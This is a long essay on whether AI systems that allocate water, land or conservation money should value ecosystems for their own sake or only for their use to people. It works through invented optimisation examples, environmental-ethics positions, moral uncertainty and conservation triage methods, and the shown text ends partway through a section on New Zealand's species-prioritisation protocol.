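# Should AI-driven resource optimisation treat ecosystems as terminal or instrumental values?

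## The decision and the terms it needs

Resource optimisation means dividing something scarce, such as river water, farmland or a conservation budget, among competing uses so that the result scores as well as possible on some measure. AI systems now do part of this work. UC Merced's *AI-Powered Irrigation System Offers Opportunities for Communications as well as Farming* (2025) describes an AI system that works out how much water the trees in a California almond orchard need and delivers it. Other systems provide information that people can use to make decisions. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages many dams in the American West, is testing AI forecasts of water availability, as Yachnin (2025) reported in *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts*. *WaterCopilot*, an assistant that the International Water Management Institute and Microsoft Research built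 for the Limpopo basin in southern Africa, answers questions about the river and issues alerts about its flow.

Anyone who lets such a system allocate water, land or money, rather than just give advice, has to instruct it on how to treat nature. Those instructions concern both species (kinds of organism that breed among themselves, such as one kind of fish) and ecosystems (communities of living things together with the water, soil and air they depend on). A marsh is an ecosystem, and the flood protection it gives a town downstream is an *ecosystem service*, a benefit people get from an ecosystem. The instructions can give the marsh a weight of its own, count only its services, or forbid the system to drain it below some level. They can also omit the marsh, which is the easiest of these options to choose by accident.

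### Objectives, limits and proxies

An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the action that scores highest on a stated *objective*, the quantity it has to maximise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word only for systems that do the searching themselves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer compared the options. A dam wall is not one either, for the same reason, but software that tries thousands of release schedules for the dam and keeps the best one is an optimiser.

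A *limit*, or constraint, is a condition the optimiser must meet, however much breaking it would improve the result. Objectives and limits used to be written as equations, but they can now be written in ordinary English. For example, *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) prompts a language-model agent to minimise a score "SUBJECT TO a hard inequality constraint limit" and leaves the agent to write its own search program. A water authority could write its rule about a wetland in much the same way.

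A model of the Muhuri Irrigation Project in southeastern Bangladesh shows how much difference one limit can make. Sultana, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiobjective Optimization Framework for Irrigation Water Allocation*, gave a standard solver ten crops, 23,076 hectares and the river flows of a dry year. With farm income as the only objective, the solution left no water in the river in any month and produced an income of 1.4968 billion Australian dollars (the currency of an earlier study whose figures they reused). They then required at least 100 gigalitres (100 billion litres) to stay in the river each month. Income fell by about 6 per cent, to 1.4080 billion, and the crop areas did not change, with the farms pumping groundwater to make up the difference. The 100 gigalitres is a benchmark from earlier work, not a measured need of that river, so the 6 per cent is not a forecast of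 what protection would cost there.

Their third run went wrong in the other direction. When protecting the river came first, the solver sent it 200 gigalitres a month, twice the target, and cut every crop to its minimum of 1,000 hectares. Farm income fell by about four-fifths, to 0.2742 billion. The river's score did not improve, because the earlier plan had already met the target in full and water above the target adds nothing to the score.

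That score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Here the designer wants a living river, and the proxy is the number of gigalitres by which its flow falls short of a monthly target. Sultana, Rizvi and Wadhawan (2026), in *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability*, used a similar count for the Rajshahi Barind Tract, in the northwest of the country, and their figures show how badly it can mislead. Their target is a share of whatever water enters the river that month. With income as the objective, the river got nothing from November to May in a dry year, and the shortfall was 195 gigalitres. In an average year the river got nothing only in February and March, but the shortfall was 452 gigalitres. The dry year looks better because less water came in, which lowered the target. In a wet year the same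 objective produced no shortfall, so a designer who had tested it only on wet-year data would have found nothing wrong.

Objectives also fail in more ordinary ways. The Rajshahi paper points out that a widely used formula for farm income counts river water that crops do not need as negative pumping and credits the plan with revenue for it. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "outer alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the objective programmers specify and the goal they intended. They distinguish it from inner alignment, which concerns trained systems that end up pursuing something other than the specified objective. Writing an instruction about nature is mostly a problem of outer alignment.

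### An invented river basin

A small river basin, which is invented, makes it possible to see what each kind of instruction does to the same wetland. Every year 100 units of water come down the river. Farms take f units and the wetland gets the rest, so w = 100 − f. Farm profit, in arbitrary units of money, is

10f − 0.05f²

The first units of farm water earn almost 10 each, and each further unit earns slightly less. The gain from one more unit is the slope of the profit curve, 10 − 0.1f. Since f = 100 − w, this slope equals 0.1w, so the last unit of farm water earns 4 when the wetland has 40 units and almost nothing when the wetland is nearly dry. The wetland has an endemic fish, a species found nowhere else, which dies out if w falls below 40. This threshold is a simplification, because a real one would be less exact and a designer would be less sure of it.

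| Water left in the wetland (w) | Farm water (f) | Farm profit | What the last unit of farm water earns | The fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 0 | dies out |
| 20 | 80 | 480 | 2 | dies out |
| 40 | 60 | 420 | 4 | survives |
| 60 | 40 | 320 | 6 | survives |

Suppose the designer gives an optimiser only the profit formula. As long as the wetland has any water, moving a little more of it to the farms raises profit. The search therefore ends at f = 100 and w = 0, with a profit of 500, a dry wetland and no fish.

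The farms gain little from this. Leaving w units in the wetland reduces their earnings by 0.05w², so keeping the fish alive would cost them 80 out of 500. The last 10 units that the optimiser takes from the wetland earn only 5 in total, but it takes them anyway because its objective gives the wetland no value.

Reservoir-control systems differ on whether their objectives include the river's ecology. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test environments for learning agents, includes a dam where the agent must meet daily water demand without letting the reservoir overflow. Its objective does not include life downstream. *MARLIN* (2025), a reservoir-management method that combines learning agents with a language model, balances ecology against safety, supply and efficiency, and specifies a minimum ecological flow.

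### Terminal, instrumental and intrinsic value

*Instrumental value* is the value a thing has as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) gives the example of a wild plant that supplies an ingredient for a medicine. The plant may also have *intrinsic value*, which is value in its own right, apart from its use to anyone. Saying that it does is a moral claim, and whether that claim is true (if moral claims can be true or false) doesn't depend on what any person or machine pursues.

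A *terminal value* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and that is a fact about the agent's goals. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the idea exact with a simple model of a decision-maker, which picks the act a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(o | a)

Here U assigns each outcome o a number, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. In his example, a sick sister either lives, which is worth 1, or dies, which is worth 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance if the agent does nothing, so the agent gives her penicillin. Her life is the terminal value because it is in U. Penicillin is not in U, so its value is only instrumental. That value comes entirely from the probabilities and would disappear at once if the agent came to believe that penicillin causes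 pneumonia.

If the objective is still farm profit, but the optimiser's model of the basin now includes the fact that the wetland cleans the water the farms use, the optimiser may well leave the wetland some water. If someone deletes that fact from the model or gets it wrong, the wetland can go dry again even though the objective hasn't changed.

Writers on AI often equate the moral term "intrinsic value" with "terminal value", the term used for machines. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a glossary entry on a site for AI safety research, says that a terminal value is "also known as an intrinsic value", and the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* also treats the terms as synonyms. But *Terminal Value* also says that an advanced AI's terminal value excludes the purpose for which its makers built it. It mentions the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose terminal value is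 the number of paperclips it has. Such a machine could exist even if nobody believed that paperclips have intrinsic value.

Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that the contrast between ends and means is different from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which concerns where a thing's goodness comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be good for its own sake because of its history rather than anything in the pen itself. A wetland that matters because it is the last home of a fish species looks like a similar case. The encyclopedia still uses "intrinsic value" for whatever is valuable for its own sake, wherever the value comes from, and that broad sense is enough for a designer's purposes.

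### What has value, and what to write into the machine

The designer therefore faces two questions. The first, what has value in its own right, is a moral question on which philosophers disagree. The second, what to write into the machine's objective, is a design question whose answer also depends on what the machine can measure and how far people trust its model of the basin. Baum and Owe (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, where they discuss how people should value things such as artificial life separately from which principles people should build into AI systems.

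Suppose a designer thinks that only people matter. She knows that the wetland protects a town from floods and supplies it with fish, but she has no good estimate of what either benefit is worth, and she knows that an extinct fish will not come back. So she has the optimiser maximise profit while never letting w fall below a fixed limit of 40. It leaves the wetland exactly 40 units and earns 420. The limit doesn't refer to people, although she set it only for their sake.

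Her moral view is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls enlightened anthropocentrism, the view that all our duties towards the environment derive from duties to the people who live in it. The encyclopedia also describes a cynical version, on which people have a human-centred reason to think in non-human-centred ways day to day, because those who do may take better care of the nature that everyone depends on. The cynic may have to hide this reason even from herself. That is less of a problem for a designer, who can keep her human-centred reasons while giving the machine a different goal.

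Suppose a designer values wetlands for their own sake, but also thinks that farmers' livelihoods matter and has other wetlands to look after. His view doesn't require him to make this one untouchable. According to the same encyclopedia entry, intrinsic value is commonly thought to create a *prima facie* duty of protection, which holds unless something weightier overrides it. So he puts a price on the wetland's water, adding 5 to the optimiser's objective for every unit left there, on top of farm profit. The optimiser now moves water to the farms only while that water earns more than 5 there. Since the last unit of farm water earns 0.1w, it stops at w = 50, where farm profit is 375 and the fish survives.

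His machine values the wetland terminally, in Yudkowsky's terms, because wetland water has its own term in the objective. Hers does not, because a limit is not part of what the optimiser maximises. But if crop prices rise so that farm profit doubles at every level of water use, the last unit of farm water earns 0.2w, his optimiser stops at w = 25, and the fish dies out. Her optimiser still leaves 40. Other terms in the objective can outweigh a terminal value, so including the wetland for its own sake does not by itself protect it.

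The designer first decides what in nature counts for its own sake, then how to rank species and places when the budget cannot cover them all. Next, the designer sets prices, corrected for scarcity and for artificial replacements, and limits that no price may override. The remaining questions are how well these instructions work with a more capable optimiser and how language models treat ecosystems in tests.

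## Deciding what in nature counts for its own sake

Philosophers have defended five main views of what has value in its own right: people alone, animals that can feel, all living things, species, and whole ecosystems. An optimiser would treat a wetland differently under each.

### People, animals and living things

Anthropocentrists hold that only human beings have intrinsic value, or that human interests nearly always outweigh everything else. Their best argument is that protecting nature needs no new moral premise, such as the claim that people can wrong an ecosystem. Ordinary morality already forbids injuring our neighbours, and the philosopher John Passmore argued in 1974 that those who dump waste, use up resources or destroy ecosystems do injure their neighbours, including people not yet born. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, quotes his conclusion that conventional morality justifies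 concern for nature "without any supplementation whatsoever".

If only people count for their own sake, it is hard to explain why cruelty to animals is wrong. Kant could object to it only because a person who is cruel to a dog may grow cruel to people. Sentientists extend direct concern to every being that can feel pleasure or pain. Peter Singer argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a pain matters equally whoever has it, so favouring one's own species is as arbitrary as favouring one's own race or sex. Singer adds up satisfactions and frustrations, so whaling could be right if people gained enough from it. Tom Regan rules this out by arguing that animals with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future have a right to respectful treatment, whatever good might come of violating it.

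Biocentrists go further. Paul Taylor argues that every animal, plant and microbe is organised towards a good of its own, which others can advance or damage even if the organism feels nothing, and that all of them have equal worth. Critics answer that this "good" is only a biological description, and that nobody has a reason to promote the good of HIV just because the virus has one.

All three views count individuals, so they have trouble accounting for rarity. Wienhues, Baard and colleagues (2023) point out in *The ethics of species extinctions* that such views usually cannot explain why saving a member of a dying species matters more than saving a member of a common one. In the basin, the endemic fish would count for no more than a carp. To fix this, Nicholas Agar has proposed that a rare animal matters more because others of its kind need it, for instance as a mate. But his proposal fails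 when only one animal is left, which is when conservationists worry most.

### The last man

The best-known argument against anthropocentrism comes from a 1973 paper by the Australian philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan. Routley imagines that the world system has collapsed and one man survives. Before he dies, the man eliminates every living thing he can, animal or plant, "but painlessly if you like". Routley asks whether the man has done anything wrong.

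Routley argued against a principle he took to be at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided that they don't harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man meets both conditions, because there is nobody else left to harm and he doesn't harm himself. Routley held that the last man still acts wrongly. If Routley is right, the principle is false, and so is any ethical system built on it.

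Two other cases in the paper are closer to ordinary life. In one, the last people on Earth farm all arable land intensively, exterminate the wild animals and fish, and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. In the other, whalers hunt the blue whale to extinction for its oil and meat without harming anyone, as the principle defines harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the last man case as an argument that natural things have intrinsic value. Lamb argues that the 1973 version commits readers only to there being some environmental ground for condemning the man, and leaves open what that ground is. Routley himself considered an amendment based only on possible usefulness, under which an act is wrong if it would harm people "were they placed in the environment", but he thought it "none too adequate". Passmore called the wanton destruction of species vandalism,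 and a vandal's fault might lie in his character rather than in the value of what he breaks. But actual usefulness to people can't be the explanation, since no people remain to use anything.

The intuition is also less stable than it looks. Lamb identifies G. E. Moore as a forerunner. In 1903 Moore asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and he thought it better that the beautiful world exist. By 1912 he had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling or consciousness. Still, opponents can't settle the question by defining value as whatever matters to humans. Routley and Routley argue in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that this definition departs from ordinary usage and contains a substantive claim that others may reject.

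In the last man thought experiment, the man destroys animals, plants, species and ecosystems all at once, so a designer who condemns him still does not know which of these to include in the AI's objective.

### Species and ecosystems as wholes

Holmes Rolston III uses the example of a rare butterfly to distinguish a species from its members. He argues that it would be wrong for collectors to wipe out the species to raise the price of the specimens they already own. He regards a species as a form of life that persists through history, with each individual inheriting the form and passing it on. Ending a species also prevents everything that might have evolved from it, so he calls human-caused extinction a "superkilling". Natural extinctions are different in his view, because they make room for new species.

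Critics doubt that a species can have interests, or value that nobody confers on it. Wienhues and colleagues also describe Ronald Sandler's view that many species have value because people value them for their own sake. Economists try to measure part of this value as existence value. Sandler's account assumes less than Rolston's but also protects less, because the basin's fish would have no value of this kind if nobody cared about it.

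Aldo Leopold, an American forester, proposed in 1949 that people should judge actions by whether they tend to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". He did not develop this "land ethic" into a systematic theory. J. Baird Callicott did so in 1980, arguing that only the community has intrinsic value and that its members matter only for what they contribute to it. On this view, culling white-tailed deer is a duty if protecting the community requires it. The same reasoning applies to people, who are also members of the community, and Regan called the result "environmental fascism".

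Callicott later gave intrinsic value to individuals as well as to communities and added two rules for settling conflicts. The first puts duties to older and more intimate communities, such as a family or a town, before duties to the wider community of living things. The second puts stronger interests before weaker ones. Because the rules can conflict, Yeuk-Sze Lo observed that Callicott needed a third to rank them, and that he generally lets the second prevail. In the basin, the first rule favours the farmers, and the second favours the fish if its survival counts as a stronger interest than the 80 units of profit it would cost to save it. An optimiser could not run on Leopold's sentence alone, and even with Callicott's additions, someone must still judge how strong each interest is.

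### Whether an ecosystem can be wronged

In 2024 a group of 33 ecologists issued the Conguillío Statement on the values and responsibilities of their profession. It asks ecologists to consider "the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems", which need space and resources to thrive. In a reply, *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, the biologist Newman shares the intuition behind the statement but objects that the ecologists assert this value without defending it.

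Newman separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that people value ecosystems for their own sake, as they might value a painting. Someone who burns the painting may wrong the people who love it but does not wrong the painting. The strong claim is that an ecosystem has value whether or not anyone cares about it, so destroying it wrongs the ecosystem itself and everyone has a duty not to destroy it. Newman accepts the weak claim. He thinks conservationists who appeal to intrinsic value usually mean the strong one but could defend their goals without it.

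A being is usually said to be capable of being wronged because it has sentience, autonomy, interests or a capacity to flourish, all of which imply a subject for whom things can go better or worse. Ecosystems have no consciousness, interests or unified welfare. They can function well or badly, but Newman distinguishes this from anyone being better or worse off, a difference that the word "thrive" blurs. Describing an ecosystem as natural or rare does not show that it matters for its own sake, and the value of its plants and animals does not automatically add up to a value of the whole.

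A defender might say that ecosystems have a different kind of value, which rests on their integrity rather than on welfare. Newman tests this with a rainforest that managers protect for its own sake by banning clearing and hunting, although an Indigenous community has lived from it for generations. Even if both the forest and the community have intrinsic value, that alone doesn't settle which should give way. If people always take priority, the forest's intrinsic value has no effect on decisions. Otherwise, somebody has to say which human interests should yield, and why.

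Ecocentrists, who attribute intrinsic value to ecosystems, can reply that wrongdoing doesn't need a victim. Routley distinguished duties concerning a thing from duties owed to it, and thought it could be wrong to mutilate a tree that has no right against mutilation. Similarly, a world with a living marsh might be better than one without it, although the marsh gains nothing from existing. Newman's welfare test doesn't rule out this position, but its defenders still have to say what makes that world better, and Moore, who once held a similar view, gave it up. As for conflicts, liberty and welfare also clash without a common scale, and few people conclude that one of them is worthless. Newman accepts this but objects that a list of values is incomplete without some account of their weight.

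The first half of his criticism matters less to a designer than to an ecologist who preaches a duty. If people in the basin value the marsh for itself, that is enough reason to give it a term in the objective, whether or not anyone can wrong it. The designer can't avoid the second half, because an objective with several terms does not define a best action until someone sets their weights.

### Where the candidates collide

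Conservationists already face these conflicts. Rats and mice that people have brought to islands across Oceania threaten endangered birds. Ecocentrists who want to keep native species will generally accept killing the rodents. In *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation*, Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues (2025) contrast these ecocentrists with "compassionate conservationists", who oppose killing sentient animals even when an invasive species threatens a native one, and with advocates of "conservation welfare", who would choose whatever causes the least suffering. Latombe and colleagues also imagine a drying lake with a large population of beavers. Diverting a nearby river would save these beavers but kill a smaller population living in the river. Even people who agree that only beavers count could disagree about whether to divert it.

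The camps disagree more deeply about suffering in the wild. Some animal ethicists see reasons to let predatory species die out, because predators cause so much pain. Oscar Horta favours extensive intervention, including feeding wild animals through the winter and vaccinating them against disease. Rolston values natural processes because they run without human direction, so he would regard much of this as destroying what he wants to protect.

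The clearest test is whether people may ever exterminate a species on purpose. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a paper in *Science* by ethicists, biologists and social scientists, examines three cases. The first is the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals. Governments have cleared it from North America by releasing vast numbers of sterilised flies, so that wild females mate without producing young. That method probably costs too much for South America, but scientists have engineered a strain whose females die unless they receive an antibiotic, so they can rear and release only males. Most of the group find the case for eradicating the species compelling because the suffering is great and research suggests that the fly is not ecologically vital.

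They reach a different conclusion about the mosquitoes that carry malaria, a disease that kills more than half a million people a year. Health workers can eliminate the parasite without exterminating the mosquito, using bed nets, vaccines and perhaps a genetic change that stops the insect from carrying it. For the island rodents, the group would rule out any genetic method with more than a negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide. Overall, they conclude that deliberate extinction is acceptable "only extremely rarely". In ASU News' *Gene editing, extinction and ethics*, Kaebnick adds that nobody can begin to defend a deliberate extinction while an alternative exists.

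Most of the group treat the value of a species as very high but finite. They also notice that people seem most willing to eliminate parasites, even though conservationists often hold that all species have equal intrinsic value.

In the basin, the choice of candidate changes the result even before anyone argues about weights. Each row of the table adds a different term to farm profit, with invented sizes. If each unit of wetland water is valued at s, the optimiser leaves 10s units in the wetland, because the last unit of farm water earns 0.1w when the wetland has w units.

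| What counts besides farm profit | Term in the objective | Water left in the wetland | The fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0 | dies out |
| Sentient animals, if their lives are good on balance | 2 per unit of wetland water | 20 | dies out |
| Sentient animals, if their lives are bad on balance | −2 per unit of wetland water | 0 | dies out |
| All living things, crops included | 3 per unit of water, wherever it goes | 0 | dies out |
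| The fish species | 200 if it survives | 40 | survives |
| The wetland ecosystem | 5 per unit of wetland water | 50 | survives |

The living-things row ends at zero because water keeps organisms alive in the fields as well as in the marsh, so the two terms cancel. "The wetland ecosystem" in the last row is still too vague for an instruction, although that row looks the safest. Its term counts water, and an invasive carp can live in water just as well as the endemic fish can. The designer has to specify whether the term protects the native community, the flow, or everything that lives there.

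The designer also has to specify which state of an ecosystem counts for its own sake. Callicott came to think that keeping a landscape as it was at some historic point preserves it artificially. Eric Katz thinks nature is valuable because it is independent of human design, so on his view a wetland whose water a machine rations may already have lost that value.

Finally, the term needs a weight relative to the farmers' crops, to the carp if someone proposes to poison them, and to people's health if the marsh breeds mosquitoes.

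### Would the camps agree anyway?

The philosopher Bryan Norton thought that these disputes matter less in practice than they seem. His convergence hypothesis, from *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), is that the two camps will support the same policies if anthropocentrists take a broad and long enough view of human interests and their opponents hold a consistent view of intrinsic value.

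Suppose the basin's wetland filters water and holds back floods, and the town values this work at 5 for every unit of wetland water. A human-centred objective then leaves the wetland 50 units, the same as an objective that values the marsh itself at 5, but only because people depend on the marsh. If an AI system designs filters and flood barriers that do the same work for 1 per unit, the town no longer has reason to pay more than 1 for what the marsh does. The human-centred optimiser then cuts the wetland to 10 units and the fish dies out, while the other optimiser still leaves 50.

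Norton's defenders can reply that human interests, broadly understood, include much that no filter supplies, since people may want their grandchildren to see the fish. A substitute can perform a function without being the original. The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species* describes a "de-extincted" mammoth as an Asian elephant with some mammoth traits, "at best a functional proxy". This reply preserves some of the convergence, but once machines can do an ecosystem's work cheaply, the camps will agree only if enough people care about the ecosystem for more than its work. Caring about it in that way is close to the weak kind of intrinsic value that Newman accepts.

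Relational values are part of that broader human interest. They concern meaningful relationships between people and nature, and among people through nature. The community in Newman's rainforest regards it as home and ancestor, and Arne Næss wrote of Saami people who identify with the rivers they depend on. A hatchery could supply these people with just as many fish and still destroy what they care about.

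IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, has adopted the Nature Futures Framework as a tool for designing scenarios. The framework puts intrinsic, instrumental and relational values at the corners of a triangle and treats the edges as gradients. Woodhouse (2026), in *Conceptualizing Irreconcilable Disagreements in the Nature Futures Framework*, argues that no gradient runs between the intrinsic and instrumental corners. A river can be both useful and valuable in itself, but it can't be both valuable in itself and *merely* useful. The edge doesn't represent a steadily widening circle of concern either, because people who value individual organisms for their own sake and people who value ecosystems that way disagree about what kind of thing matters, not how many things do.

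Policies can range from light protection to strict, but Woodhouse shows that people's values don't determine which policy they favour. Horta and Rolston both attribute intrinsic value to something in nature but want opposite things done, while someone who cares only about human benefits could favour strict wilderness protection. Norton's argument therefore depends heavily on his condition that intrinsic value be "consistent". Woodhouse suggests either emptying the middle of the triangle or mapping policies separately from values and asking people how they connect the two.

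Woodhouse is right that the distinction between terminal and instrumental value is binary, but it determines little about what happens to the wetland. A designer who values the wetland's water at 0.1 per unit has given it terminal value, yet the optimiser leaves it a single unit. Woodhouse's warning against inferring values from policy preferences matters more for AI. If a system learns its objective from past allocations in which the wetland always received 50 units, that record fits a town that wanted filtration as well as it fits one that loved the wetland for its own sake. The two towns would choose differently only when another way to filter water became cheap.

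### Calls to widen AI ethics

Until recently, few people who wrote principles for AI considered any of this. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2021 survey by Andrea Owe and Seth Baum, who looked for work that values nonhumans for their own sake. They found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, and 38 of 44 chapters in an Oxford handbook on AI ethics. In the handbook's other chapters, the only nonhumans given dedicated attention were AI systems. Owe and Baum call for more consistent consideration of nonhumans but deliberately set aside how much weight nonhumans should get relative to people. That is reasonable in a first appeal to a field, but it doesn't give designers an instruction they could use.

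In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) proposes that AI should not harm the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth as an interdependent whole. One argument for this rule starts from human interests. AI should not harm humans, and harming the biosphere harms humans, as damage to a body eventually harms its organs. Another argument starts from the possibility that the biosphere has moral rights of its own.

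The difficulty is in how Korecki defines "harm": as large-scale destruction that living systems cannot repair, or more simply as a reduction in the number of living beings they can support. Death as such does not count, because killing is part of how the biosphere works. The loss of one small marsh and one fish species might not count either, especially if the irrigated fields hold more organisms than the marsh did. The argument from human interests is also most convincing for planet-wide damage, and few local water allocations cause damage near that scale.

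Korecki acknowledges the worry that such an AI might kill people because people damage the biosphere, and suggests that the rule protects people because they are part of the biosphere. But if the death of an organism does not in itself harm the biosphere, the rule doesn't protect individual people, and a designer would have to add that protection separately. Korecki also says that an AI following the rule would have to balance the many objectives of the systems that make up the biosphere, but gives no weights for them. Korecki advises using AI to understand the biosphere before trying to optimise it, though an authority that must allocate this summer's water can't wait for that.

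### Acting without a settled answer

Suppose the basin's designer gives a 45 per cent chance to the view that only people count, 30 per cent to the view that the wetland is worth 5 per unit of water, and 25 per cent to the view that the fish's survival is worth 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the wetland provides no services. Under these views, the wetland would get 0, 50 and 40 units of water respectively.

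The designer could act on the single most likely view. The wetland then gets nothing and the fish dies out, even though the designer thinks this is probably a serious loss.

Another method is to weight each view's values by the view's probability and maximise the total, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for theories whose values are comparable. Each unit of wetland water then counts for 1.5 and the fish for 50. The optimiser leaves 40 units, which scores 530. The best score without saving the fish is about 511, at 15 units. But if the third view valued the fish at 100 instead of 200, the optimiser would leave 15 units and the fish would die out. The optimiser's choice changes at 125, and there is no agreed way to convert the value of a species into the units of a theory about farm income. Wienhues and colleagues report that Norton met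 a similar problem in setting priorities among endangered species, and traced many of the difficulties to the lack of a single scale for their values.

Voting avoids the conversion. If each view casts votes in proportion to its probability, 40 units beats any smaller amount by 55 to 45, and any larger amount by at least 70 to 30. This remains true when the fish is worth only 100, since the third view would still give up 80 in profit to save it. But a view with 51 per cent of the votes would win every time. Nick Bostrom has proposed an imaginary parliament in which delegates for each moral theory bargain, so that minorities keep some influence. The delegates have little to trade when the decision concerns a single wetland, but across many rivers the wetland's delegates could concede one to save another.

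A designer could also ask the people concerned. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, distinguish between theories that start from what moral subjects value and theories on which something is valuable whatever anyone thinks. To apply the first kind, a designer must still decide whose views count, how to find them out, and how to resolve disagreements. Farmers voting alone might choose to dry out the wetland, and including the town in the vote might change the result. Kaebnick and colleagues would usually give local people priority in decisions about local changes, but they think that the complete extinction of a species may also concern people far away. The basin's fish lives nowhere else, so by that reasoning its survival may also concern people outside the basin.

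The last approach is to avoid doing anything that can't be undone. In the basin, that means a limit of 40 units while the argument continues, because the farmers can have their water back in any later year. Critics say this kind of precaution overlooks the harm it can cause and can support opposite actions at once. If the marsh bred malaria mosquitoes, deaths in the town would also be irreversible, so the rule would forbid both draining the wetland and keeping it.

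## Ranking species when the budget cannot save them all

The basin has one threatened fish, but a national conservation agency may have hundreds of threatened species, each needing different work, and too little money for all of them. New Zealand's Department of Conservation, for example, has a biodiversity budget of about NZ$360 million, and its staff estimate that preventing extinctions would take another NZ$207 million a year (*Public Speech at Lincoln University*, 2026).

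*Conservation triage* means dividing a budget that cannot save every species according to how much each unit of money will probably save. The word "triage" comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients when they cannot treat everyone at once. Hugh Possingham, an Australian scientist who helped develop the method, compares it to packing a knapsack with a 20-kilogram limit. *Who Lives, and Who Dies* (Gilman, 2018) quotes him: "Everything that they put in means something else comes out." The task suits an optimiser because even 30 projects can be combined in more than a billion ways.

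### The Project Prioritization Protocol

Liana Joseph, Richard Maloney and Possingham published the best-known method, the Project Prioritization Protocol, in 2009. They developed it for New Zealand's Department of Conservation. The agency first states its objective and lists its threatened species. It then draws up a project for each species, estimates what the project would cost and achieve, and gives it a score:

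score = W × B × S / C

W is the species' weight, or how much its survival counts compared with that of other species. B is the benefit, or how much the project, if it works, raises the species' chance of being secure. S is the chance that the project works, and C is its cost. B × S is therefore the expected gain in the species' chance of survival, and dividing by C gives the gain per unit of money.

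Cullen (2011), in *Prioritising and evaluating biodiversity projects*, describes how New Zealand assigned values to these terms. The benefit was the change in a species' chance of being secure in 50 years, and experts judged the chance of success. Species with fewer close relatives got a larger weight. If a species belongs to a genus of two species, in a family of three genera and an order of five families, its weight is 1/(2 × 3 × 5), or 1/30. A species that is the only one in its order has a weight of 1.

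The formula can rank the most endangered species highly. A species that will almost certainly die out without help has a lot to gain, so its B is high. It drops down the list only if the work is expensive or unlikely to succeed.

### Four species and a budget of 10

Suppose an agency has 10 units of money and four threatened species, all of equal weight. The figures are invented.

| Species | Benefit (B) | Chance of success (S) | Cost (C) | Expected gain (B × S) | Score |
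|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Frog | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Snail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Parrot | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The best plan funds the orchid, the frog and the snail. It costs 7 of the 10 units and raises the expected number of surviving species by 1.26. The best affordable plan that includes the parrot funds only the parrot and the frog. It uses all 10 units and raises the expected number by only 0.94. An agency that started with the species with the most to gain would choose this second plan, because the parrot and the frog have the highest B.

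The agency funds the parrot only if its survival counts for more than the others'. If the parrot's weight is W, funding it and the frog is worth 0.54 + 0.40W. When W is above 1.8, this exceeds the 1.26 from funding the frog, orchid and snail, so the agency gives up the orchid and the snail for the parrot.

An optimiser that compares whole plans will find that switch, but a simple ranking may not. Suppose the parrot's weight is 3, which raises its score to 0.15 and puts it third, above the snail. An official who works down the list funds the orchid and the frog, cannot afford the parrot with the remaining 7 units, and funds the snail instead. That plan is worth 1.26, while the frog and the parrot together are worth 1.74. The error matters less with hundreds of small projects, because a cheap project can usually use up most of the leftover money.

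Overlapping projects cause a similar problem. *Optimal Project Prioritization*, the guide to oppr, a free software package for choosing conservation projects, works through a simulated case with 70 projects and 40 species. The exact solver fully funds the projects ranked first to fourth and ninth for cost-effectiveness, but none of those ranked fifth to eighth. Highly ranked projects may help the same species, so funding all of them can mean paying twice for the same benefit. When the guide gives the species very unequal weights, the solver keeps only five of the ten actions it had chosen before.

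A budget of 15 pays for all four species and raises the expected number of surviving species by 1.66. But if the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 29 per cent.

### What happened in New Zealand and New South Wales

When Joseph, Maloney and Possingham tried the protocol on 32 New Zealand species, the budget covered 16 projects with equal weights but only 11 when they weighted the species by value. The choice of projects mattered because costs varied widely. Cullen reports a retrospective comparison that scored each species' condition from 0 to 1 every year, with and without management, and added up the differences. One unit of improvement cost about NZ$41,000 for the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile, on the Brothers Islands and about NZ$2.3 million for the takahē, a flightless bird.

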